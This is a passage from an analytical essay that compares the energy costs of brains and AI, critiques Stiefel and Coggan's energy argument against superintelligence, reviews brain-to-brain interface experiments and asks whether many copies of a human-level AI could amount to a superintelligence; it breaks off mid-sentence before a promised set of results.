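of which the brain's share is about 4.4. By Olin-Ammentorp's comparison, 22 megawatt-hours would train a language model with about 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, put the training of a frontier model on the order of 50 gigawatt-hours, though they give no source for the figure. That would bring about 2,300 people to the age of 25.

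However, a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. If a model that took 50 gigawatt-hours to train answered a billion prompts a day for a year, training would add 0.14 watt-hours to each prompt, a little over half the energy used to answer the median prompt. With a tenth as many prompts, it would add 1.4 watt-hours to each. Spreading the energy a person uses in their first 25 years over a career of 72,000 working hours adds about 300 watt-hours to each hour, or 600 watt-hours to the two-hour memo.

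Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this kind of comparison in 2026 when he said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) describes the remark as a defence of AI's growing energy use that equates human intelligence with machine intelligence.

The arithmetic is on Altman's side as long as a great many people use the model. But the comparison works badly as an argument that AI saves energy. People don't grow up in order to write memos, and they go on eating when a model writes the memo for them, so the 22 megawatt-hours are spent either way. The electricity for a training run is extra. It is also hard to draw a line around what counts as training. A model learns from text that millions of people wrote, all of whom had to grow up first, and a complete account would charge some of that to the model. (It would also have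 to charge a child for the parents and teachers.)

Over the 25 years, a person also gains abilities that a training run doesn't give a model. A child can learn to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, as Zador and colleagues point out, and people go on learning from whatever happens to them. Most AI systems stop learning when training ends. A user can put a new fact into the prompt, but the model has to process it again in every new conversation, whereas a person who takes ten seconds to learn it has used 1,000 joules and may remember it for years. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, say the brain uses orders of magnitude less energy for a lifetime of learning than AI does. That is true when one brain is compared with one large training run, but not when the training energy is divided among enough users, unless their needs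 keep changing and the model needs constant retraining.

### Chips that work more like brains

Engineers have tried to get some of the brain's efficiency by copying how it works. In ordinary chips, moving data to and from memory takes far more energy than doing the arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips put memory and processing close together, and many of them compute only when a spike arrives. A camera built on the same principle has pixels that respond only when the light on them changes, so it uses very little power while nothing moves.

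IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses, and used about 63 milliwatts while detecting people and vehicles in video. IBM measured 46 billion synaptic operations per joule on a typical network, about a seventy-fifth of Olin-Ammentorp's lower figure for the brain. Matching even 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 390,000 of these chips, drawing about 25 kilowatts.

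In 2023 IBM reported that a later chip, NorthPole, recognised images with a twenty-fifth of the energy needed by a graphics chip made with a similar process. NorthPole doesn't use spikes, but it keeps the whole network in memory beside its computing circuits, so much of the benefit of copying the brain may come from not moving data. Its memory holds only a few hundred megabytes, so larger networks have to be divided among many chips.

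Spiking chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 save the most energy when few of their neurons are active, but most current AI models keep nearly all of theirs active. Zador and colleagues think wider use will depend on new algorithms designed for such chips, since trimming existing models to fit them doesn't work as well. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside graphics chips rather than replace them. The Australian company BrainChip already sells a neuromorphic chip for cameras and sensors that have to run on very little power. Zador and colleagues' target for ten to twenty years from now is a machine that matches today's large AI clusters on less than a kilowatt.

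## Would a superintelligence need more power than the world can supply?

A superintelligence that imitated human brains in full biological detail would need far more power than the world can supply, but one that only had to match what brains can do probably wouldn't. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, today's chips could run a million human-level minds on about as much power as a large city uses.

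### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy makes superintelligence highly unlikely on present-day chips. They estimate the power it would need by multiplying four numbers:

power needed = E × f × G × s

- E is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work. They use 2.7 × 10¹³.
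- G is the number of people the machine has to surpass, 8 billion.
- s is the margin by which it has to surpass them. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often expect a superintelligence to exceed humans as humans exceed apes.

The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 percent of the sun's output. If the machine has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States and about 270 times the average output of all the world's power stations. That average was 3.6 × 10¹² watts in 2025, based on figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

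Stiefel and Coggan called this a "hard limit" in an earlier version of their paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the published version, they call it a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" and allow that a superintelligence is possible in principle, perhaps in a machine built from organic molecules. They also invite readers to try other values in the equation, but say any reasonable values will give a power requirement far above what a large industrial country uses.

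### The cost of simulating a mouse's neurons

The largest of the four numbers, f, comes from a simulation by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model a mouse brain in realistic detail. The project's co-director, Felix Schürmann, told DataCenterNews that modelling a single neuron takes about 20,000 differential equations. Stiefel and Coggan use a run that simulated 10 million neurons of mouse cortex. The computer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than 8 hours to simulate one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than the real tissue.

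A whole mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons, and they assume that a human brain has a thousand times as many again. Scaling up the power in proportion gives 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, still at the slow speed. They then compare this with the brain's 12 watts:

2.7 × 10⁹ / 12 = 2.25 × 10⁸

The paper gives 9 × 10⁸, which is four times too high, and then multiplies by 30,000 to correct for the simulation's slowness. The multiplication is valid because simulating one second of thought takes 2.7 gigawatts for 8 hours, or 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, while a brain uses 12 joules. Correcting the division makes f about 6.5 × 10¹², and surpassing one person then takes 2.3 × 10¹⁴ watts.

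A factor of four makes little difference to a number this large. A more serious problem is that the brain's own power cancels out. Stiefel and Coggan get f by dividing the power of the simulation by the power of the brain, and the equation then multiplies by the power of the brain again. The answer would be the same whether the brain used 20 watts or 2. They say f is even higher, because some of the 12 watts goes on upkeep and not on computation, but that correction cancels out too. The equation gives the power needed to run Blue Brain's simulation in real time for 24 billion people, and does not measure how efficient brains are.

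That energy use also depends on the hardware and software. By the paper's figures, Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, did about 15 times as many operations per joule as the Blue Brain machine, although a simulation might not be able to use all of them. In *CoreNEURON* (2019), Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues rewrote the core of a standard program for simulating neurons, and existing models then ran two to seven times faster with identical results.

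In 2025, American and Japanese researchers simulated nearly 10 million neurons of mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute (*Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025), which is about 900 times faster than the Blue Brain run. Most of the gain came from using a bigger machine. Fugaku runs at more than 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (GeekWire, 2025), about 200 times the speed of Blue Brain's computer. That leaves a factor of four or five for better software and differences between the two models.

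### Does equal intelligence need equal detail?

The argument depends most on the premise that a machine as intelligent as a person has to do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they argue that it would still have to do the same amount of computation, because each neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a complicated way that simple artificial neurons can't reproduce. They call their estimate a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells and much of how synapses change during learning.

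They compare a brain and a computer to an ox and a car, which are very different but need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. This comparison undermines their own estimate, because a car can pull the cart without reproducing the ox's muscles and digestion. The energy needed to simulate an ox would be a poor guide to the car's fuel use. Similarly, their figure for f measures the energy needed to imitate the brain's parts, which may be far more than the energy needed to do what the brain does.

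Brains also use a lot of energy to imitate chips. Suppose a person does a chip's arithmetic on paper, at one operation every ten seconds. Their 20-watt brain would use 200 joules per operation, while an Nvidia H100 doing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. By this test the brain is about 300 trillion times less efficient. That gap is larger than Stiefel and Coggan's figure for chips imitating brains, but it shows only that brains are bad at imitating chips.

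People who build detailed brain simulations usually want the detail for its own sake. Dueweke explains in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* that the Fugaku model lets researchers see how damage from diseases such as Alzheimer's might spread through a network of neurons. A simulation for that purpose has to include the biology, but a program that proves theorems or plans a journey may not need it.

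Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s without simulating any neurons. Stiefel and Coggan accept that AI may be superhuman at chess, but they argue that a formal game is very unlike dealing with the real world. They exclude written text for a similar reason, saying that a program isn't as intelligent as a person just because it recombines its training data faster. Success at some tasks doesn't prove general intelligence, but people use their brains for these tasks, so the successes show that at least some of what a brain does can be done without its biological detail.

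Language models can use far less electricity than a simulated human brain would. On the corrected figures, simulating one minute of human thought would take as much electricity as the world generates in 21 minutes. Our World in Data cites an International Energy Agency estimate that an AI agent uses around 50 watt-hours on a request that involves reasoning. The same amount of electricity would run the simulated brain for about two billionths of a second.

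Stiefel and Coggan suggest that a machine that reproduces what a brain does without copying its precise biology might be a thousand times more energy-efficient. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it. But once their division is corrected, a thousandfold saving lowers the power needed to surpass one person to 230 gigawatts, about a fifth of the American generating capacity they cite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. The machine would be extremely expensive, but a large country could generate enough power to run it.

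Chiel, Coggan and colleagues repeated the original result in 2026. They write that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They also say it may not be possible to know how efficient the brain is without a biological counterpart to the FLOP, which is a good reason to be cautious about any value of f. They think language models don't even attempt the dynamic thinking that people excel at. They may be right that current AI lacks something important, but neither paper gives evidence that the missing part needs trillions of times as much computation.

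### How many people does it have to surpass?

Requiring the machine to surpass all 8 billion people at once raises the power estimate by nearly ten orders of magnitude. Stiefel and Coggan argue that because humans are social, the fair comparison is with the combined intelligence of the species. They acknowledge that a group's output does not grow in proportion to its size, but they multiply by 8 billion anyway. It is doubtful that abilities add up in this way, and the total also counts babies and people who are asleep.

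Their own definition of superintelligence is much less demanding. It covers any artificial system "significantly more intelligent than humans" that can solve problems people can't. A machine could meet that definition without outperforming everyone on Earth combined, and it could be dangerous well before meeting it.

The margin of three is also a guess, since brain size predicts ability poorly. But replacing 3 with 30 would add only one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other terms.

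### The equation with different numbers

In place of the Blue Brain simulation, the equation can use an estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain's abilities. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would do, given the right software. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so one chip working at about half its rated speed would be enough for one brain. At 700 watts a chip,

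power needed = 700 × G × 3

The table gives the results for this and for other estimates of what a brain is worth.

| FLOP/s to match one brain | To surpass one person | To surpass a million | To surpass 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 21 watts | 21 megawatts | 170 gigawatts |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.1 kilowatts | 2.1 gigawatts | 17 terawatts |
| 10¹⁷ | 210 kilowatts | 210 gigawatts | 1,700 terawatts |
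| 10²¹ | 2.1 gigawatts | 2,100 terawatts | 17 million terawatts |

If a brain is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine that does three times as much thinking as one person needs about as much power as an electric kettle. A machine that does three times as much thinking as everybody alive needs 17 terawatts, which is nearly five times the world's electricity and most of the 20 terawatts of energy that the world uses in every form. The world could not power that machine, at least with today's chips. Carlsmith thinks 10²¹ FLOP/s would very likely be enough to match a brain, and even at that figure a machine could surpass one person on about 2 gigawatts.

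For one person, the corrected Blue Brain figure is about 110 billion times the kettle's 2.1 kilowatts. Better hardware accounts for a factor of only about 260, some of which comes from the H100's use of less precise numbers. The rest comes from the amount of computation. Scaled up to a human brain running in real time, the Blue Brain simulation would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, roughly 400 million times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s behind the kettle figure.

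### What the kettle leaves out

The 700 watts covers only the chip. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which would raise the figure for a million people from 2.1 gigawatts to about 5. Real companies seem to need somewhat less power than that, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, using about 1.9 gigawatts. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, or 3.4 gigawatts to surpass a million people.

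Memory could add much more to the power demand, since enough H100s to store even the lowest estimate of the information in a brain would draw half a megawatt. With batching, a million identical copies of a mind could share those chips. But if each copy kept learning and had to store its own weights, the chips for all of them would draw about half a terawatt, before applying the margin of three. Designers could reduce this by moving rarely used weights to storage that draws less power.

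The biggest gap is the software. Nobody has written a program that runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and does everything a human brain does, and nobody knows whether one is possible. Tripling the computing power also may not make a mind three times as capable, or let it do anything a person couldn't do with more time.

### Power that already exists

By November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, not counting cooling, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 in Memphis. These are estimates, and a site doesn't always run at full capacity.

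Colossus 2 has computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the chips run at half their rated speed, Colossus 2 could match the computation of 1.1 million brains, or triple that of about 370,000. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

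Stiefel and Coggan also argued in 2023 that superintelligence was unlikely because few researchers were working on general AI. That argument is weaker now. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needed to train a leading AI model has roughly doubled every year, and language models are now the fastest-growing source of AI's demand for energy. If the trend continues, American AI data centres could draw 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Using OpenAI's figure of 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, 100 gigawatts would be enough to surpass about 30 million people threefold, even if chips became no more efficient.

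## Could brains linked together think better than one brain?

Several brains joined electronically might solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Researchers have linked rats, monkeys and people, but no experiment has shown a linked group outperforming its best member. In most of these experiments, a lamp, a button or a spoken word would have worked better than the link. The links carry very little information, usually a single yes or no at a time, and the signal is often wrong.

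### What gets lost between two brains

A brain-to-brain interface records activity in one brain and uses it to stimulate another. The signal loses information at almost every step.

Recording misses nearly all the detail of the sender's brain activity. Electrodes in the cortex can detect the spikes of single neurons, but only a few dozen or a few hundred among many millions. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses sensors on the scalp and needs no surgery, but it picks up only the blurred total activity of huge numbers of cells. A computer then decodes the recording, in practice by guessing which of two messages the sender intended, and discards the rest. Transmission over a cable or the internet loses almost nothing. Stimulation is crude because a current or magnetic pulse excites whatever cells are nearby. It can give the receiving brain a cue, but it can't recreate the sender's pattern of activity.

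### Two rats and a lever

Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues reported the first link between two animals' brains in 2013, in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*. One rat saw a light come on above one of two levers and pressed that lever for water, while 32 electrodes recorded from its motor cortex. A computer turned the firing into a number of electrical pulses and delivered them to the motor cortex of a second rat. The second rat had only these pulses to guide it, with many meaning the right lever and few meaning the left.

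The first rat chose correctly 96 percent of the time and the second 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers unplugged the stimulation cable, the second rat did no better than chance. In another version, the first rat felt the width of a gap with its whiskers, and the second rat chose correctly 62 percent of the time. The second rat did equally well when the first was in Brazil and it was in the United States, although the average transmission delay rose from 20 to 232 milliseconds.

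These percentages can be converted into bits. If a rat chooses correctly with probability p, and both kinds of mistake are equally common, each choice carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the correct lever. The first rat's choices carried about 0.75 bits. In training, when a computer sent the second rat perfect cues, it was right 79 percent of the time, which is 0.25 bits. With cues from the first rat's brain, it got only 0.06 bits. More than nine-tenths of what the first rat knew about the light was lost on the way.

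So the pair did worse than its better member, and a light above the second rat's lever would have helped that rat far more than the link did. Pais-Vieira and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a network of brains might solve problems that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve, but nothing in the experiment supports this.

A 2013 experiment by Sam Deadwyler and colleagues came closer to passing on an ability. According to *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, they recorded activity from the hippocampus of rats doing a short-term memory task and delivered it to untrained rats, which then did the task better. This method could speed up training, but the experiment doesn't show that two linked rats can remember more than one trained rat.

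### Four rats and a weather forecast

*Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on groups of three or four rats. In one task, electrodes gave all four rats one of two patterns of pulses, and a computer tried to identify the pattern from the activity of their neurons, giving more weight to those that had been most reliable. It was right 74 percent of the time for the group and 61 percent for individual rats. When the rats were anaesthetised, the group's score fell to 61 percent, so the result depended on the animals being awake and attentive.

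The 61 percent is an average, so it doesn't show that the group beat its best rat. The rats exchanged no neural signals in this task. The computer pooled their responses, and any vote would bring some improvement. If four independent voters are each right 61 percent of the time, and a coin settles ties, the majority is right about 67 percent of the time. Favouring the reliable neurons may explain the rest. Larger samples of neurons also gave better results, so one rat with four times as many electrodes might have done as well as four rats.

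In a memory task, the rats did pass signals on through a computer, which decoded the pattern from the first rat, sent it to a second, then to a third, and finally back to the first. The message stayed correct through all four stages 35 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when a single rat handled every stage and 6 percent by chance. Accuracy per stage was therefore about 77 percent for the group and 63 percent for the single rat, whereas one bit of ordinary computer memory would have stored the message without error.

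In the weather forecasting experiment, the rats only had to tell two patterns apart, and the computer could have applied the forecasting rule without them. One rat received a pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and two others received one for air pressure. The computer combined their answers using a rule the researchers had written, in which rising temperature and falling pressure make rain more likely. It then sent the result to all three rats as another pattern to identify. They got the whole sequence right 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without stimulation.

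### Three monkeys and one arm

In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) had three monkeys move a virtual arm together. Each monkey sat in its own room and saw only two of the three dimensions in which the arm could move. A computer decoded the movement each monkey intended and averaged the signals of the two monkeys that shared each dimension. Over 11 sessions, the trio's success rate rose from 20 to 78 percent.

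No signals went into the monkeys' brains, so this was only half of a brain-to-brain interface. The monkeys followed the group's progress on a screen. Their teamwork seems to have improved, since they were already well trained individually and the decoding of each brain showed no steady improvement. If any one monkey stopped trying, the other two could still reach the target.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not report how well one monkey could do the same task while controlling all three dimensions, so the group can't be compared with its best member. In a simpler task, two monkeys shared control of the arm, using either hand-operated joysticks or their brain signals. They reached the target in 0.7 seconds with joysticks, less than half the 1.86 seconds they took with brain signals, and their success rates were similar.

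### Links between people

*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes an early link between two people. The sender watched a computer game but had no controls. When an enemy rocket appeared, the sender imagined moving a hand. An EEG system detected this and triggered a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex of the receiver, who was about a mile away. The receiver's hand jerked and hit a touchpad, which fired a cannon at the rocket.

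Three pairs destroyed 83, 25 and 38 percent of the rockets. They destroyed none when the researchers turned the magnetic coil over so that its pulse could not move the receiver's hand. The first pair also shot down 38 percent of the friendly planes. The receiver didn't have to think about the game, and the link worked less well than a button pressed by the sender would have. For safety, the researchers left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which limited the link to 0.05 bits a second.

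Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. The sender imagined moving their hands for a 1 or their feet for a 0. A robot then held a magnetic coil over the receiver's visual cortex at an angle that either made the receiver see a flash of light or didn't. The receiver wore an eye mask and earplugs, and the robot made similar movements for both signals, so that the receiver couldn't tell them apart by touch or sound.

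The researchers encoded each word in 20 bits and sent it seven times to correct for errors, so at 2 bits a minute the 140 bits would take 70 minutes. The error rates were 11 percent for "hola" and 4 percent for "ciao", but the repetition allowed a computer to recover both words. The receivers reported only flashes and did not perceive a word. The bits travelled by email, which could have sent the word directly.

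A 2015 experiment, *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, used a similar link to answer yes-or-no questions, with up to 20 seconds for each answer. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to three people. Two senders watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, so EEG could detect which one they had chosen. The receiver, who couldn't see the gap the block had to fill, saw a flash produced by a magnetic pulse for each sender who chose "turn" and no flash for each who chose "don't turn". The receiver then chose using the same kind of flashing lights, and the senders could correct that choice in a second round.

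Five groups got 81 percent of the blocks right on average. The researchers reversed one sender's message in 10 of the 16 trials, and the receivers learned from the flashes alone to trust the other sender. This is the most interesting result, because the receivers were weighing evidence and not just obeying a signal.

Even so, the groups did worse than their reliable senders on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The reliable sender passed on about 0.34 bits per decision and the unreliable one about 0.05. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their small samples could bias these figures by about 0.045 bits, nearly as much as the unreliable sender passed on. The design also gave groups little chance to outperform their members, because both senders saw the whole screen and neither could add to what the other knew.

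Later work has not gone much further. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a systematic review, found that even the more complex applications sent only binary information. A more recent survey, *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), still uses BrainNet as its example of linked brains and describes an "Internet of Brains" as a future concept. According to the survey, faster mobile networks should help make such links practical, but BrainNet sent too little data to need a faster network.

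### One bit against 200 million axons

The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second, with fairly similar rates across 17 languages. Even if BrainNet made a decision every second, which would be very fast for such equipment, it would carry less than 1 percent as much information.

Implants have far more channels. The Utah array, which people have used in research since 2004, has about 100 electrodes, and the device that Neuralink first implanted in a person in 2024 has 1,024. In one monkey in the arm experiment, 384 electrodes picked up 410 to 501 neurons, so one neuron per electrode is a reasonable rough assumption. The table also uses Cannell's assumption that each axon carries 10 bits a second.

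| Link | Channels | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 1 | at most 0.05 bits a second |
| BrainNet, reliable sender | 1 | about 0.34 bits per decision |
| Speech | 1 voice | about 39 bits a second |
| Utah array | about 100 electrodes | up to 1,000 bits a second |
| Neuralink implant | 1,024 electrodes | up to 10,000 bits a second |
| Corpus callosum | about 200 million axons | about 2 billion bits a second |

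The last three figures are estimates of what the neurons might carry, not of what a computer can decode or a second brain can understand. At Lennie's lower firing rate, all three would be about a thirtieth as large. At either rate, the bundle joining the two halves of one brain has about 200,000 times as many channels as the Neuralink implant. A single optical fibre could easily carry 2 billion bits a second, so the hard part is getting signals in and out of cells.

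A much richer link may exist naturally between Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in Canada in 2006. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family and doctors have described one twin responding to what the other sees, tastes or feels, but they also say the twins have separate personalities and sometimes disagree.

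If these accounts are right, two brains that grow up connected can learn to use each other's signals. But most of the evidence comes from journalists, relatives and informal tests. No published controlled study seems to have measured how much information crosses the bridge, or tested whether the twins solve problems better together than either would alone. Their connection also formed before birth, so it is weak evidence of what adults could learn to do with an implant.

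### Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom thinks brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence. *SRG 4*, another post from the online reading group on his book, summarises his reasons.

He points first to the health risks. Surgery can cause bleeding or infection. Those risks may be worth taking for someone who is paralysed, but they are harder to justify for a healthy person who can talk. Equipment outside the skull avoids the risks of surgery, but so far it has carried hardly any information.

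He also argues that the senses are hard to compete with, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Zheng and Meister found that the eye already takes in vastly more information than people use in their actions, so a wider channel into the brain would add to that surplus. It could still help if it delivered information in a more useful form, but none of the experiments has tested that.

Bostrom's third reason for doubt is that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for copying a thought from one to another. In the experiments, researchers avoided this problem by agreeing on a code beforehand. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* points out that earlier links involving humans used brain areas that didn't correspond. In the "hola" experiment, for example, an imagined hand movement became a flash of light. The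 flash meant "1" only because the researchers had decided it would, as in Morse code.

Brains can learn new codes, but the second rat needed extensive training to learn just two meanings for the pulses. A code rich enough for complicated ideas might take years to learn, as a language does, and people can already share such ideas through language.

Rao and colleagues give the best reason for linking brains directly rather than relying on language alone. A surgeon or a violinist can't tell a beginner exactly how to move each finger, because much of that knowledge isn't available to conscious thought. A direct link might carry it. However, a skill is stored mainly in the strengths of the expert's synapses, and the spikes those synapses produce are suited to the expert's own brain and muscles. Reproducing those spikes in a beginner's brain may not have the same effect.

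### Adding connections inside one brain

Linking a brain to itself would avoid the problem of matching two people's concepts. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, the blogger tsvibt proposes electrodes that detect spikes in one part of the cortex and excite neurons in a distant part. Space limits the brain's long-range axons, and wires might get around that limit.

A smaller number of links might help if they joined brain areas that have little connection now. One of tsvibt's examples is sending signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, to the visual cortex, which might then find patterns in a person's thoughts as it does in images. This might take only tens of thousands of connections. tsvibt presents the proposal as speculative and advises against trying it without much more study, including animal trials.

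The post also raises serious objections to its own idea:

- The brain already has over 200 million axons in the corpus callosum alone, so a noticeable increase might take millions of new links.
- Every electrode may damage the cells around it. If each link killed ten neurons at each end, a million links would kill 20 million, or about 0.1 percent of the neurons in the cortex.
- Electrodes may be able only to excite cells. A real axon can send different signals to different synapses, and the receiving cells can send signals back that help the connection learn.
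- The brain may already have all the connections it can use. Neurons could be close to their limit for other reasons, or people might need better ways of thinking more than better hardware.

On the last point, tsvibt replies that inherited differences in intelligence must come from differences in the brain itself. The link between shorter paths and higher IQ also gives the idea some support. But those paths developed along with the rest of the brain, and nobody has shown that adding connections to an adult's brain makes the person smarter.

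The damage and the crude signals would also affect a link between two people. In tsvibt's view, such a link might not be much more interesting than talking, although "something interesting could emerge" from the higher bandwidth.

### Speed, energy or ability?

Linking people's brains could speed up their work only by shortening the time they spend communicating, because it would not make their neurons faster. By Amdahl's law, it would help little with a job that was mostly separate thinking. Fast wires within one brain could reduce signal delays, but only on the connections they replaced.

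Saving energy would be harder. Two brains use 40 watts, plus the power for the equipment, so they would use less energy than one brain only if they finished a task in less than half the time. The four rats' brains used about four times as much energy as one rat's to raise accuracy from 61 to 74 percent.

The most plausible gain from linking brains is in ability, because members of a group can know or notice different things. To show this gain, researchers would have to give each person a different part of the evidence, then compare the linked group with its best member and with an unlinked group whose members could talk.

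## Can many human-level minds amount to a superintelligence?

A large group of human-level AI systems could probably far outperform any person or human organisation at work that can be divided into parts or whose answers are easy to check. Adding more systems helps much less when each step depends on the one before, or when all the systems share the same blind spot. In one large controlled comparison, teams of AI agents did no better on average than a single agent with the same computing budget.

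### The argument from copying

Linking people's brains is hard because signals have to get in and out of living tissue and each brain represents ideas in its own way. Copies of a program have neither problem. Once one human-level mind runs on a computer, its owner can run as many copies as the chips and power allow. The copies can work day and night and exchange files almost instantly. If one copy learns something useful, it can add the lesson to notes that the others read, or developers can train the lesson into the weights that every copy uses. A company could therefore go from one such mind to a million without anyone working out how to make a mind smarter than a person.

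A company that has just trained a model already has the chips to run many copies of it. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text does. Suppose a cluster trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 3.5 million tokens a second. The same chips could generate about 10 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies that each generate 10 tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk. The real number of copies would be lower, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train.

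Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes his forecast that they could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He goes well beyond the basic argument by also assuming that each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

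In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with an imagined planet that has the communications technology of today's Earth and a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. That number depends on people differing in talent. A million copies of one ordinary mind would not include an Einstein, although a developer who managed to train a mind that talented could copy it 700,000 times.

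### What people gain from groups

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016) that most inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and few from lone geniuses. On their account, a society innovates faster when more people are in contact, when they learn from each other accurately, and when they differ in what they know and try. In a 2014 experiment, Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to use an image-editing program and pass on what they had learned to the next group. After ten rounds, people who could learn from five predecessors were much more skilled than people who could learn from only one.

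AI copies would do very well on numbers, contact and accuracy, but badly on variety, at least if they all came from the same model.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always been social. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to language, writing and institutions, which connected minds without improving any single brain. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the wider economy, but the system as a whole could manage it. They expect AI to develop the same way, through billions of people and even more AI agents working together, and think the idea of one giant mind is "almost certainly wrong".

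The history shows that organisation can add a great deal to what individuals can do, but not that it can replace individual ability, because all of these examples started with human brains. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but they haven't developed bookkeeping.

Psychologists have tried to measure how much a group's ability depends on its members. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the smartest member. It was higher in groups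 whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, members' own IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no reliable difference. The dispute isn't settled, because in 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined data from 22 studies and again found a group factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill.

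If Bates and Gupta are right, the surest way to improve a group of AI copies is to improve the model. Woolley's view implies that even very capable copies could make a poor team until somebody trains them to cooperate. The experiments on both sides compared small groups and didn't measure how much a group gains by growing, so we can't infer much from them about a million minds. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on people and AI agents, describes an inverted U for both, in which adding members helps up to a point and then starts to hurt.

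### Copies against speed

Suppose a research project would take one person 100 weeks. Any number of workers could share 95 weeks of it, but the other 5 weeks are steps that must happen in order. By Amdahl's law, even unlimited copies of a human-level mind would need those 5 weeks, so they could finish the project at most 20 times faster.

A faster mind also shortens the steps that must happen in order, but not the time spent waiting on the outside world. If 2 of the 5 weeks are spent waiting for cells to grow, the results are as follows.

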